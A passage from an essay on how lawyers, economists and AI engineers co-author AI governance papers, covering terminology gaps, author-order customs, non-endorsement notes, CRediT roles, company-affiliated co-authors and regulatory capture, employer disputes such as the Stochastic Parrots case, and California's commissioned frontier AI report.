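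The choice of word can also favour one party. "Memorisation" describes what happened to the model in training. "Extraction" describes what a user later did to get the text out, and "regurgitation" means that the model produced memorised text, whether or not the user wanted it. Cooper and Grimmelmann observed that AI companies' replies to copyright lawsuits usually discuss extraction and regurgitation, which draws attention to the user's prompts. In one reply, Anthropic used forms of "extraction" four times and never used "memorization". A judge who treated the words as synonyms might not ask whether the company had already made a copy in training.

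In machine learning, "unlearning" traditionally means removing the effect of particular training examples from a trained model, partly to meet the right to be forgotten in European data protection law. Policymakers may mistakenly take it to mean that the model will no longer produce certain content. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2024) explains that removing information and suppressing outputs are different goals, and that achieving one does not guarantee the other.

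Suppose a regulator orders a company to make its model unlearn someone's home address, and the company adds a filter that stops its chatbot from giving the address. The regulator may think the matter is closed, but the address is still in the weights, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the filter. Conversely, a company could remove every image from the *Star Wars* films from its training data and find that its image generator still draws a recognisable Darth Vader, because it has learned from photographs of people in costume.

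Anderljung and colleagues explained in a footnote to their proposal on frontier AI that they used "open source" for any model that is freely available online, even under a licence that restricts its use. They acknowledged that computer scientists often reserve the term for releases without such restrictions. If a law exempted "open-source models" from some duty, a legislator using the broad meaning would expect the exemption to cover a model whose licence forbids certain uses. An engineer who understood the term narrowly would tell the developer that the model was not exempt, and the developer would not know whether the duty applied.

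The same authors explained in another footnote that they had avoided "general-purpose AI" because the EU's AI Act and other laws already used it. Each footnote took a few lines and prevented a misreading. Somebody on the team has to know both meanings of a term to write such a footnote, and that is easier when a lawyer and an engineer edit the same paragraph than when each sends in a finished section.

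### Research on mixed teams

Most research on how people from different disciplines work together concerns science in general. In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries*, Cummings and Kiesler (2005) studied 62 collaborations that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. Researchers on projects with many disciplines reported about as many good results as those on projects with few. Projects spread over many universities were less well coordinated, and their researchers reported fewer good results.

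This suggests that distance can be a greater obstacle than a difference in training, which may also be true for a law professor and a computer scientist writing a paper together. But the researchers judged their own projects, which were funded research programmes rather than single papers. A project can also report many publications even if its members never understood each other's work.

*Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) comes closer to the subject. It reviews 37 proposed ways of documenting AI systems and 22 empirical studies of how such documentation works. One purpose of the documentation is to help people with different jobs collaborate. For example, engineers describe how a system works, and a compliance team checks the description against the law and writes back with limits on how the system may be used.

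The studies found that staff had too little time and too few incentives to write the documents, that communication between parts of an organisation was poor, and that the task did not fit into daily work. The form of a document can also be an obstacle. Technical reports on models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 can run to more than 50 dense pages, which may suit AI researchers but not a compliance team. The two authors selected studies for relevance and interpreted them qualitatively, so the review identifies obstacles but does not measure how common they are.

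It also concerns colleagues in organisations, whose situation differs from that of co-authors. A lawyer whose name will appear on a paper has more reason to ask what a number means than a compliance officer who receives a long report. But the lawyer still cannot check the technical half if it is written only for machine learning researchers.

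## What the author list says about order, contribution and agreement

The same position in an author list can mean different things on different papers, because a team of technical and policy researchers has several customs to choose from. Markus Anderljung is first of 24 authors on *Frontier AI Regulation*, last of 59 on the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development, and eleventh of 33 on the survey of technical AI governance. *Frontier AI Regulation* lists its six main contributors alphabetically, which puts Anderljung first. The 2020 report lists most of its names roughly in order of contribution, so last place there means a small part. A machine learning researcher who didn't know this might conclude that Anderljung did most of the work on *Frontier AI Regulation*, supervised the 2020 report and helped a little with the survey.

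### Name order by field

In most of computer science, the order of names reflects how much each person did. Pei, Yang and Wu (2025), in *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams*, tested this with the source files of papers written in LaTeX, a typesetting system. Researchers often define their own LaTeX shortcuts, which leave traces of who wrote what. In 76,749 computer science papers from 1994 to 2020, estimated contribution was highest for the first author and fell with later positions. In 1,194 economics papers, it was about the same in every position. The method detects writing, so it can miss someone who had the main idea or ran the experiments.

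*Understanding gender equity in author order assignment*, from make4all, summarises a study of papers from three leading conferences in machine learning and human-computer interaction between 1996 and 2016. The most junior author was more likely to come first and the most senior to come last, but for women these effects disappeared or even reversed. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) notes that the main conferences in theoretical computer science, such as STOC and FOCS, list authors alphabetically, whereas the large AI conference AAAI does not. A cryptographer and a machine learning engineer on the same governance paper may therefore expect different things from its author list.

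Economists usually list co-authors alphabetically. In *Alphabetized co-authorship in economics reconsidered*, Wohlrabe and Bornmann (2022) examined 125,559 co-authored articles published from 1990 to 2013 and found that 70% listed names in alphabetical order. The share was 80% for articles with two authors and 54% for those with more. In the five most prestigious journals, it ranged from 83% to 96%.

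Some of these lists are alphabetical by accident. If two authors rank themselves by contribution, their names will still come out in alphabetical order about half the time. Waltman (2012), in *An empirical analysis of the use of alphabetical authorship in scientific publishing*, corrected for this. With n authors there are n! possible orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) and only one is alphabetical, so:

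share who chose alphabetical order = (observed share − 1/n!) ÷ (1 − 1/n!)

For the two-author economics articles, this gives (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50, or about 60%. Waltman applied the correction to joint publications from 2007 to 2011 in all fields. The table shows the fields most relevant to AI governance.

| Field | Alphabetical | Alphabetical by choice (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 72.3% | 58.0% |
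| Political science | 60.8% | 36.3% |
| International relations | 59.9% | 35.0% |
| Computer science, theory and methods | 48.6% | 32.6% |
| Law | 55.5% | 31.5% |
| Public administration | 48.1% | 20.3% |

No other branch of computer science reached 15%. Across all fields, the share who chose alphabetical order fell from 8.9% in 1981 to 3.7% in 2011. Economists have also been moving away from it, since about 2005 according to Wohlrabe and Bornmann. *Order and disorder*, a newsletter on research data, found that the decline continued up to 2024. Unlike engineers, policy authors therefore have no single custom. An economist probably expects alphabetical order, but a political scientist or a lawyer has to ask which order a paper will use.

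Many lawyers have little experience of either custom, because most law review articles have one author. Hayashi (2022), in *The Small and Diversifying Network of Legal Scholars*, studied 67,472 articles in 100 leading American law reviews. About 94% of those from the 1980s and 86% of those from the 2010s had a single author. The share of joint articles rose from roughly 5% a year in the early 1980s to over 15% by 2019. *The dominance of teams*, by Cotropia and Petherbridge, used a different sample and found a rise from 8.8% in 1992 to 15.5% in 2006. Hayashi's figures probably understate joint work by lawyers, because they exclude peer-reviewed journals, where much of the joint empirical work appears, and articles with more than ten authors.

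A legal scholar who makes an uncompromising argument about what the law should be may write alone because nobody else holds exactly that view. Someone used to this sees a signed article as a personal statement, so signing a plan with 23 other people is a bigger step for them than for a machine learning researcher.

*The Evolution of Scientific Credit* (2025) distinguishes norms that order authors by how much they contributed from norms that order them by something else, such as the alphabet or seniority. Either kind works if everyone knows which is in use. When technical and policy researchers write a paper together, people often don't know, so the team has to explain its choice in a note.

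### Three author notes

The note on *Frontier AI Regulation* uses asterisks to separate two kinds of significant contribution among the six people in the first alphabetical list. One asterisk marks writing and research, and two mark editing and detailed input. Both kinds include convening people and setting the paper's direction. Readers can therefore tell the main writers from the main editors, which they couldn't do from the order alone. The 18 people in the second list have no asterisks, so any of them might have written a passage, commented on a draft or attended a workshop about the paper.

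The first version, from July 2023, listed Jade Leung before Anton Korinek, although the order was alphabetical according to the note. By the fourth version, in November 2023, Korinek came before Leung. The original order was probably a slip, but someone who noticed it might suspect a hidden ranking, and anyone who cites the paper by its first three names will credit a different person depending on the version.

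Waltman's measure for partly alphabetical author lists counts the neighbouring pairs of names that are in alphabetical order. The score is −1 if no pairs are in order and 1 if all are, and chance would produce about 0. In the fourth version of *Frontier AI Regulation*, 22 of the 23 pairs are in order, for a score of 0.91. The exception is Jess Whittlestone followed by Shahar Avin, where the second group begins. In the 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues, 30 of the 58 pairs are in order and the score is 0.03, as one would expect if the alphabet played no part.

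The five leaders of the 2020 report contributed equally, according to their note, and the other authors are listed "roughly in order of contribution". Because the order is rough, a difference of two or three places means little, but a difference of 50 probably means something. Gillian Hadfield, the scholar of law and economics, comes sixth, directly after the leaders. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, is second to last, which means that he contributed less than most of the others. On an ordinary machine learning paper, a famous professor in that position would look like a supervisor.

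Even equal authors have to be listed in some order, and readers remember whoever comes first. *Trends in Equal-Contribution Authorship* (2026) found that biomedical teams mostly use equal-contribution labels for people at the start of the list. *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research* (2026) observes that such a label only superficially addresses the tension, because people still care whose name appears first. The 2020 report, which has become known by Brundage's name, does not list its equal leaders alphabetically, and the note does not explain why Brundage comes first.

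Reuel and Bucknall, who led a paper with 33 authors, put their own names in random order and asked others to cite it as "Reuel, Bucknall, et al." so that both names would appear in short citations. They did not explain the order of the other 31 names, which is not alphabetical. The last four are academics at Stanford and Oxford. This may follow the machine learning custom of listing senior people last, but that is a guess from their positions.

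### What a signature commits an author to

All three papers carry a non-endorsement note, a statement that being an author does not imply agreement with everything in the paper. The note in the 2020 report exempts the five leaders, who therefore stand behind the whole text, and the note in the survey exempts Reuel and Bucknall. The note on *Frontier AI Regulation* exempts nobody, not even the six main contributors, and adds that the authors' organisations do not necessarily endorse the paper either. The three author lists have 116 places in total, and the notes commit the holders of only seven to the full text. The others may well agree with nearly all of it, but a reader cannot infer that from their names.

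Medical journals expect more. In ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that every author should meet four conditions:

- a substantial contribution to the design of the work, or to obtaining, analysing or interpreting its data
- drafting the text, or reviewing it critically for important intellectual content
- final approval of the version for publication
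- agreement to be accountable for all aspects of the work, so that any question about its accuracy or integrity gets a proper investigation

All four conditions for authorship also apply to large groups, whose members should be able to take public responsibility for the work and have full confidence in each other's work. Anyone who meets fewer than four belongs in the acknowledgements. Fundraising, general supervision of the research group or language editing does not make someone an author.

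A non-endorsement note does not necessarily break these rules. A lawyer could approve a paper that recommends licences for AI developers, answer for the accuracy of its facts, and still think that making developers pay for the harm they cause would work better. But Brundage and colleagues and Reuel and colleagues disclaim endorsement of "all aspects" of their papers, and ICMJE asks authors to be accountable for "all aspects" of the work. The disclaimers do not distinguish between a recommendation someone dislikes and a factual claim someone never checked. Someone who commented on a single section of the 2020 report might meet the condition on critical review, but could hardly have looked into a disputed claim about secure chips.

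ICMJE wrote its rules for medicine, and they do not bind these authors. The Council of Science Editors acknowledges in *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities* that the four conditions are "not always practical" now that people from many disciplines contribute to one paper. Even so, the two fields treat agreement very differently. ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone a paper thanks, because even an acknowledgement may imply agreement. In AI governance, people can disclaim agreement with a paper that lists them as authors.

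The case for the note is that requiring every author to agree with every sentence would be worse. The organisers would have to remove whatever anyone objected to, or do without the people who objected, so the paper would lose either its definite proposals or some of its expertise. Researchers whose employers are cautious about policy might be unable to sign at all. A hardware engineer who has corrected the section on chips should get credit for it without having to take a position on antitrust law.

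The case against the note is that it stays in small print on the first page, while the names go wherever the paper is cited. An official who hears that 24 experts from leading companies and universities have proposed licences for frontier AI will probably take this as a sign of consensus, and the organisers benefit from that impression even though they have disclaimed it. Readers also can't find out what any particular author rejects. The note lets most of the authors distance themselves from a recommendation that turns out badly, though all of them can claim a share in one that turns out well.

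This matters less for a survey that mostly avoids taking sides on policy, such as the one by Reuel and colleagues, than for a regulatory proposal, where the recommendations are the reason for publishing and a reader needs to know who supports them. At a minimum, the leaders should answer for the whole text, as they did in the 2020 report. A team could also ask each author which main recommendations they support and print the answers. With 24 authors and a handful of recommendations, that would fit on half a page.

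### CRediT and the work it leaves out

A contribution statement sets out what each author did, whatever the order of names. The most common format is CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles: conceptualization, data curation, formal analysis, funding acquisition, investigation, methodology, project administration, resources, software, supervision, validation, visualization, writing the original draft, and reviewing and editing. An author can have several roles, and several authors can share one. According to *Order and disorder*, about 30% of the research publications in one large database had a CRediT statement in 2024.

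A hypothetical paper proposes requiring AI companies to report serious accidents to a regulator. An engineer collects 200 past accidents and writes software to sort them. A lawyer works out whether the regulator already has the power to demand reports. A convenor raises the money, runs a workshop and asks officials how many reports they could handle.

| Work | Person | Nearest CRediT role | Fit |
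|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting and cleaning the accident records | Engineer | Data curation | Good |
| Writing the sorting software | Engineer | Software | Good |
| Calculating which accidents the duty would cover | Engineer | Formal analysis | Good |
| Interpreting the regulator's legal powers | Lawyer | Investigation | Poor |
| Raising the money | Convenor | Funding acquisition | Good |
| Choosing whom to invite and running the workshop | Convenor | Project administration | Poor |
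| Consulting officials | Convenor | Investigation | Partial |
| Writing the first draft | Lawyer and engineer | Writing the original draft | Good |
| Finding wording that all three accept | Convenor | Reviewing and editing | Partial |

CRediT has no role that properly fits the legal work. Its "formal analysis" role means applying statistical, mathematical or computational techniques to data, and "investigation" mainly means doing experiments or collecting evidence. Neither covers reading a statute and arguing about what it permits, although the whole proposal may depend on that. "Project administration" covers both booking a room for a meeting and deciding whom to invite, and the choice of participants can shape a paper's conclusions more than any single section does. Consulting officials is partly a way to gather evidence and partly a way to find out what a government would accept, and a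 reader might want to know that the same person did both.

CRediT has no term for legal analysis, so the lawyer is credited with "investigation" and a share of the writing, while the engineer gets a separate role for each stage of the data work. Someone who counted roles would think the engineer had done far more. Describing contributions in a plain sentence avoids this. In their 2025 paper on extracting books from language models, Cooper and colleagues stated that Lemley and Cyphert had led the legal analysis.

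No format can settle who deserves to be an author. ICMJE encourages journals to publish each person's contributions, but notes that this doesn't resolve how much work, or what quality of work, qualifies someone for authorship. CRediT also doesn't record whether each author agrees with the paper, so a paper with a complete table of roles could still need a non-endorsement note.

### AI tools as authors

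Editors' bodies broadly agree that an AI system cannot be an author. ICMJE's reason is that a chatbot cannot take responsibility for the accuracy, integrity and originality of the work. *Recommendations on the Use of AI in Scholarly Communication* (2024), from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), also strongly recommends against listing AI as a co-author. The preprint server arXiv adopted a similar rule in January 2023 and asked authors to report significant use of AI tools.

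ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance in January. Under its *Use of AI by Authors*, journals should ask authors at submission whether they used AI, and authors who did should explain how in both the cover letter and the paper. They should disclose help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data or figures in the methods. Failure to disclose can count as misconduct. An organiser who followed Brundage's advice to use AI for copy-editing and suggesting references would have to disclose that use to a journal with these rules.

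Some researchers credit AI anyway. In *ClawXiv*, a preprint about a publishing system for work by people and AI together, Kornai (2026) treats AI models as co-authors because of their "substantive intellectual contributions". The contribution statement lists what Claude Sonnet 4.6 added to one revision, including material on economics and governance. Kornai reviewed and accepted every AI revision and is the responsible author for all versions. ICMJE would reject the AI co-authorship because the models cannot answer for the work. Most human authors on the three governance papers have not agreed to answer for their whole paper either, but readers can contact them with questions about their part.

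## Co-authors who work for AI companies

A paper's affiliations show who employs its authors. *Frontier AI Regulation* has 24 authors, eight of whom listed an AI company or its research lab, including three of the six main contributors. Another author, Yonadav Shavit, listed Harvard University but did the work as an independent contractor for OpenAI.

| Company | Main contributors | Other authors |
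|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Jade Leung, Cullen O'Keefe | Miles Brundage, Gillian Hadfield |
| Google DeepMind | Joslyn Barnhart | Lewis Ho |
| Microsoft | None | Eric Horvitz |
| Cohere For AI | None | Sara Hooker |

All four companies sold AI models or products built on them, so a licensing scheme for frontier AI could have affected each of them directly or through a competitor.

### What company staff know

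AI companies keep much about their systems secret, which makes their employees valuable co-authors. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind announced Gopher, which performed better on many tests, 19 months later, in December 2021. But as Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, Gopher's documentation suggests that it already existed in December 2020, so the real gap was about seven months. DeepMind's staff knew that a year before outsiders did. Anyone designing rules to take effect before a dangerous capability spreads would want to know the real gap.

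Staff also know how developers work, so they know which rules developers could follow. Training a frontier model can take several months, and developers commonly save a copy partway through to check its progress. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring a safety assessment then. They also noted that developers often use a model internally, or have hired workers test it, before releasing it widely. A licence that applied only to wide release would not cover any harm from that earlier use. The paper doesn't identify who contributed these points. Outsiders could have learned them by asking, but a co-author from a company can raise them before anyone thinks to ask.

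This knowledge comes from someone whose employer has a stake in the conclusions. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a former congressional staffer's account of a hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. According to the staffer, they gave Congress real expertise mixed with points that suited the company. Similarly, a company author who says that a proposed test is impractical may be right, saving the employer money, or both.

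The employer can also benefit from the paper. OpenAI put *Frontier AI Regulation* on its website on 6 July 2023, with a note that the authors' organisations did not necessarily endorse it. The company could therefore present the paper as an OpenAI publication without committing to any of the recommendations.

### The charge that companies helped write their own rules

Critics of this arrangement worry about regulatory capture, in which an industry turns the rules meant for it to its advantage. Policymakers who know they don't understand a technology turn to people who do. In AI, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), those people often work at dominant companies with an interest in the outcome. The paper warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture instead.

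Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning research and teaching group fast.ai, made a similar case against *Frontier AI Regulation* four days after OpenAI posted it. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) observed that many of the paper's authors had links to OpenAI and Google, or to organisations funded by those companies' investors. The essay began as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for the paper's weaknesses, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Howard for feedback.

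Most of the essay discusses the proposal's effects rather than who wrote it. Howard argued that a general-purpose model, like a computer, cannot be made impossible to misuse. The only way to guarantee safety is to keep the full model inside the company and give the public a restricted service such as ChatGPT. But people with the full model can study it, adapt it and use it to build better ones, so they would pull further ahead of everyone else. Licensing would make this worse, because newcomers would need permission to try to match the leaders. The licensing board would also be an attractive target for regulatory capture.

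Howard argued that if AI turns out to be merely a significant technology, licensing might lead to some capture of a fairly valuable market, which society could live with. But if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, Howard warned, licensing would give a few companies an advantage over everybody, including the governments that were supposed to regulate them. Howard would rather regulate risky uses of AI and require disclosure, while leaving development open. The essay also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who listed five risks of letting only a handful of companies build the best models, including regulatory capture and worse security problems from relying on so few models.

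The proposal was also close to what one of the companies, OpenAI, was publicly asking for. Seven weeks earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models.

The authors had anticipated many of these objections. They wrote that self-regulation was unlikely to give enough protection and that governments would have to intervene. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities and might be excessive for the models of 2023. They suggested that governments could subsidise smaller developers to help them comply. They also wrote that, to prevent capture, regulators should hire people who understand AI, consult many interest groups and rely on independent experts. Officials could rotate between jobs and wait before joining a company they had regulated. Some of the authors later described their group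 in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, as a "broad coalition" from academia, think tanks and industry.

The statement about self-regulation doesn't address Howard's objection, which was to government licences themselves. The measures against capture are a better response, but a legislature could adopt the licences without those measures.

One passage better supports the charge that companies would write their own rules. It suggested that AI developers, together with civil society and academia, could try out safety practices that might become standards and eventually legal requirements. This made practical sense because few people outside the companies had tested such models. But whoever designs the first version of a practice has a large influence on any law based on it.

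### What research on industry influence has found

Wei and colleagues interviewed policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. The experts included current and former congressional staff, academics, think-tank researchers and grantmakers, but nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked whether any were missing and which mattered most in AI.

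Agenda-setting (influencing which problems and solutions policymakers discuss) came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, advocacy such as lobbying in 13, and industry influence over academia in 10. Companies' control of information, including how little OpenAI had published about GPT-4 compared with earlier models, came up in 9 interviews, and policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives in 7.

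A joint paper can serve several of these purposes at once, since it proposes an agenda and has the authority of both academics and engineers. It can do so even if its company authors sincerely hold every view in it. The former congressional staffer who described the hearing said that companies can support people who already agree with them instead of paying anyone to change their mind. On this account, the influence comes from the jobs, money and computing power that let those people write the paper while people with other views do something else.

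Other results fit the charge less well. Most interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that companies would weaken regulation or prevent it, and only three discussed using regulation to shut out competitors. One of those three thought that legal barriers hardly mattered when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Several said that companies wanted rules for particular uses of AI rather than for general-purpose models. Howard's plan was closer to this approach than the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, so agreement with company lobbyists is a poor test of whether a proposal serves the public.

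By September 2025, all the American frontier companies opposed strong regulation to some degree, according to the forum post *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025). This makes it harder to believe that they had a lasting plan to protect themselves with licences. But it doesn't show what they wanted in 2023, because companies can change their positions. Their employees may also never have shared their views.

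The interviews show what experts had noticed, which may differ from what changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and the table may have prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues also questioned whether some accusations of capture were sincere, because companies sometimes make them when it suits their interests. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes how researchers searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence and found 27 patterns. But news stories are unlikely to record how an employee changed a paragraph in a shared draft. Neither study tests whether papers with company co-authors recommend different policies from papers without them.

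### When an employer objects

The best-documented dispute of this kind concerns *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the risks of large language models. Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's team on ethical AI, wrote it with four other Google employees and two outsiders, Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, and Angelina McMillan-Major. The group consisted of researchers on technology and language, with no lawyers or economists, and the paper criticised a kind of system important to Google's business. The draft covered the energy and cost of training, bias in text from the internet, research effort diverted from other approaches, and how easily fluent text can fool people. Bender told MIT Technology Review that one or two authors could not have produced the draft, which cited 128 works (*We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru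 out of Google*, 2020).

Gebru and Google agree that the company asked for the paper to be withdrawn, as Fortune (2020) reported, but they disagree about the review and how her job ended. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from each side.

Gebru wrote that more than 30 researchers had received the paper for comment and that Google's public relations and policy staff had known about it before the authors began writing. For two months, those staff only asked for updates. Then, at a meeting called with a few hours' notice, a senior manager said that the authors had to retract the paper within about a week. The objections were in a confidential document that Gebru's manager could read aloud, and Gebru was not allowed to know who had written it.

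Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. They submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers from several parts of the company then found that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google named everyone consulted, and Google accepted this as a resignation. Gebru says that Google fired her.

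Some Google employees disputed Dean's account in a letter described in VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020). They said that a subject expert and Gebru's manager had approved the paper in September, and that managers later told the authors to retract it or remove their names. Both accounts of the timing could be partly true if a manager approved the paper before the full review took place.

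Dean's explanation for the retraction is less convincing. Authors can usually add missing references, and Bender was open to doing so. Dean said Google wanted its reviews to be as rigorous as those of academic journals, but a journal normally sends authors written comments and often lets them revise. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

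The paper came out in 2021 under four names, which Language Log's *Stochastic parrots* lists as Bender, Gebru, McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The last is an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's ethical AI team with Gebru. The list omits the other three Google authors, so a reader who relied on it would underestimate how much Google's staff had contributed.

Dave and Dastin of Reuters reported in December 2020 that Google had also added a review for "sensitive topics" to its usual checks for matters such as trade secrets. Employees said the new review had started that June. In one case, a senior manager told researchers writing about recommendation technology to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google declined to comment. The reporters could not establish whether Gebru's paper had gone through the extra review. Insurance Journal ran their story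 as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

A similar dispute arose at OpenAI over a policy paper. Helen Toner sat on the company's board while working at a Georgetown University think tank. In October 2023, Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels published *Decoding Intentions*, about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI credible. The paper compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with its competitor Anthropic's decision to delay a chatbot. The *New York Times* reported that Altman complained to colleagues that criticism from a director carried a lot of weight and could harm OpenAI, which was under federal investigation. Toner defended the paper as academic work.

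The board dismissed Altman that November, but he returned within days and Toner left the board. In 2024 Toner said that Altman had lied to other directors to try to get her removed over the paper. She also said the directors had already been seriously discussing his dismissal, so the paper was at most one cause among several. In March 2024 Altman said, without naming Toner, that he had believed a former director was harming OpenAI and that he should have handled the matter "with more grace and care".

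Brundage's departure from OpenAI in October 2024 was friendlier. He wrote publicly that people now examined OpenAI's publications from so many angles that it had become hard to publish on every important topic. He also wanted to be more independent and to be seen that way. He thought it reasonable for companies to set some limits on publishing and had helped write OpenAI's, but those limits had become too restrictive for him. OpenAI said it supported his decision. An employer can therefore influence what its staff write without ordering a retraction, and readers cannot detect the papers that employees decide not to start.

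### Disclosure, outside leads and company reviewers

Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticised a 2024 article in which 17 authors called for strong evidence of a risk before policymakers took far-reaching action. Five of the authors had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and World Labs. In October 2024, the authors added a notice that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but didn't name the companies. Casper and colleagues argued that a policymaker might read a call for more evidence differently after learning that some of its authors had a stake in regulation. An overlapping group did list such ties in a journal article in July 2025.

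Critics suspected authors with company ties of wanting too much regulation in *Frontier AI Regulation* and too little in the 2024 article. Readers therefore can't tell from a recommendation alone whether it would benefit a company, and they need to know the authors' interests in both cases.

A useful disclosure statement would cover shares, consulting and grants as well as jobs. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) drew on press investigations into academics who received industry money after expressing views that suited the industry. Some then published more papers along the same lines without disclosing the money. The statement would also say whether an employer had reviewed the paper and asked for changes, which would have told readers a good deal about *Stochastic Parrots*. Disclosure does not change the text, however, and does not reach people who hear only the title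 and the authors' names.

Putting someone from outside the companies in charge can change the text, because the lead authors choose the question, the contributors and the final wording. It also protects the paper if an employer objects. Google could tell its staff to take their names off *Stochastic Parrots*, but it had no such power over Bender, who had tenure at a university. *Frontier AI Regulation* only partly followed this approach. Both corresponding authors came from outside the companies, but half of the main contributors worked at one.

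Academics already usually lead collaborations with companies in technical AI research. *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (Yamauchi and Katsurai, 2024) examined 20,549 papers from two large AI conferences between 2010 and 2023. About 9% had authors from both companies and academic institutions, and academics led most of those. Their content did not differ significantly from that of other papers, but the comparison covered technical research and provides little evidence about whether a policy proposal favours a company. An academic who depends on a company for computing power or data may also have less freedom than being first author suggests.

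A team can also ask company staff to review a draft and thank them without making them authors. The reviewers can still point out a test that wouldn't work, while people without a direct stake decide what to recommend. But because the reviewers join late, they may correct a bad idea without getting the chance to suggest a better one.

This arrangement can also make industry influence harder to see. *Frontier AI Regulation* thanks 35 people in its acknowledgements without naming their employers. One is Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which is not among the paper's listed affiliations. A paper with company reviewers should list each reviewer's employer and the parts they commented on.

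Including company staff as full co-authors is easier to justify on a survey of technical problems than on a proposal for licences that their employers might need or want competitors to need. Such a proposal should have lead authors from outside the companies. Company staff should sign or review only the technical sections, and the first page should state their interests.

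## Reports commissioned by governments

The organisers of an independent paper choose its question, authors and intended readers. When a government commissions a report, it makes some of those choices itself, and officials are waiting for the result. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) is a good case for studying the effect of this, because California enacted a law on the same subject less than four months after the final version came out, and the two texts can be compared.

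### An appointed team

The commission followed Governor Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a California bill by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors, all under a new state board. Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security, and that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. According to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *What They Are Saying*, Newsom then asked a working group for such an analysis to help the state develop workable guardrails.

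He chose its three leaders: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that Li had lobbied against SB 1047. The report lists Li under Stanford and does not mention World Labs, the AI company she co-founded.

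The leaders recruited the other authors from their own institutions. Of the 23 people named, 14 came from Stanford, five from Berkeley and four from Carnegie. The report has enough authors to be a megapaper by Brundage's definition, but far too few institutions. The two lead writers were Rishi Bommasani, a computer scientist at Stanford, and Scott Singer of Carnegie. Another 13 were in a writing and editing group, including Cooper, who ran the book-extraction experiments, and Reuel, who co-led the survey of technical AI governance. Some wrote first drafts, while others edited or analysed comments. The opening pages state that the work does not represent the authors' institutions. Unlike the independent papers with non-endorsement notes, they do not add that an author may disagree with parts of it.

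The request also limited the subject. Bommasani and colleagues understood California's governor to be asking mainly about frontier models, so they left out AI's effects on jobs, the environmental impact of data centres, and many kinds of misuse. The team behind the 2020 report on trustworthy AI development had narrowed its subject too, but to match its members' expertise.

### A public draft

The Joint California Policy Working Group published a draft report on 18 March 2025. The final version names 24 reviewers of that draft, eight of whom listed a law school as an affiliation. Several of the 24, including Anderljung, Brundage and Hadfield, had worked on the independent papers. Anyone else could comment through a web form with five questions, according to the AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group*. The group received more than 60 submissions,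 with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society.

The final version, dated 17 June, has a section on these comments and what the authors changed. Some respondents thought compute thresholds were necessary and others wanted the authors to reject them more firmly, though all agreed that they had serious flaws. The authors strengthened their criticism, concluding that training compute should not be used alone and works best as a first filter that takes little effort to apply. They also added new evidence of risk and a discussion of whether forcing companies to disclose information could violate their right to free speech.

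Some respondents objected to comparisons with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The authors recorded the objection but kept the comparisons, and wrote that they still disagreed with many of the criticisms they had summarised.

The 2020 report also had outside reviewers, but it does not show their objections. The California summary lists objections without names, because respondents were promised privacy on the form, so readers cannot tell whether a defence of compute thresholds came from a company that would fall below them. Some respondents, such as the AI Alliance, published their own submissions, though.

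### What entered SB 53

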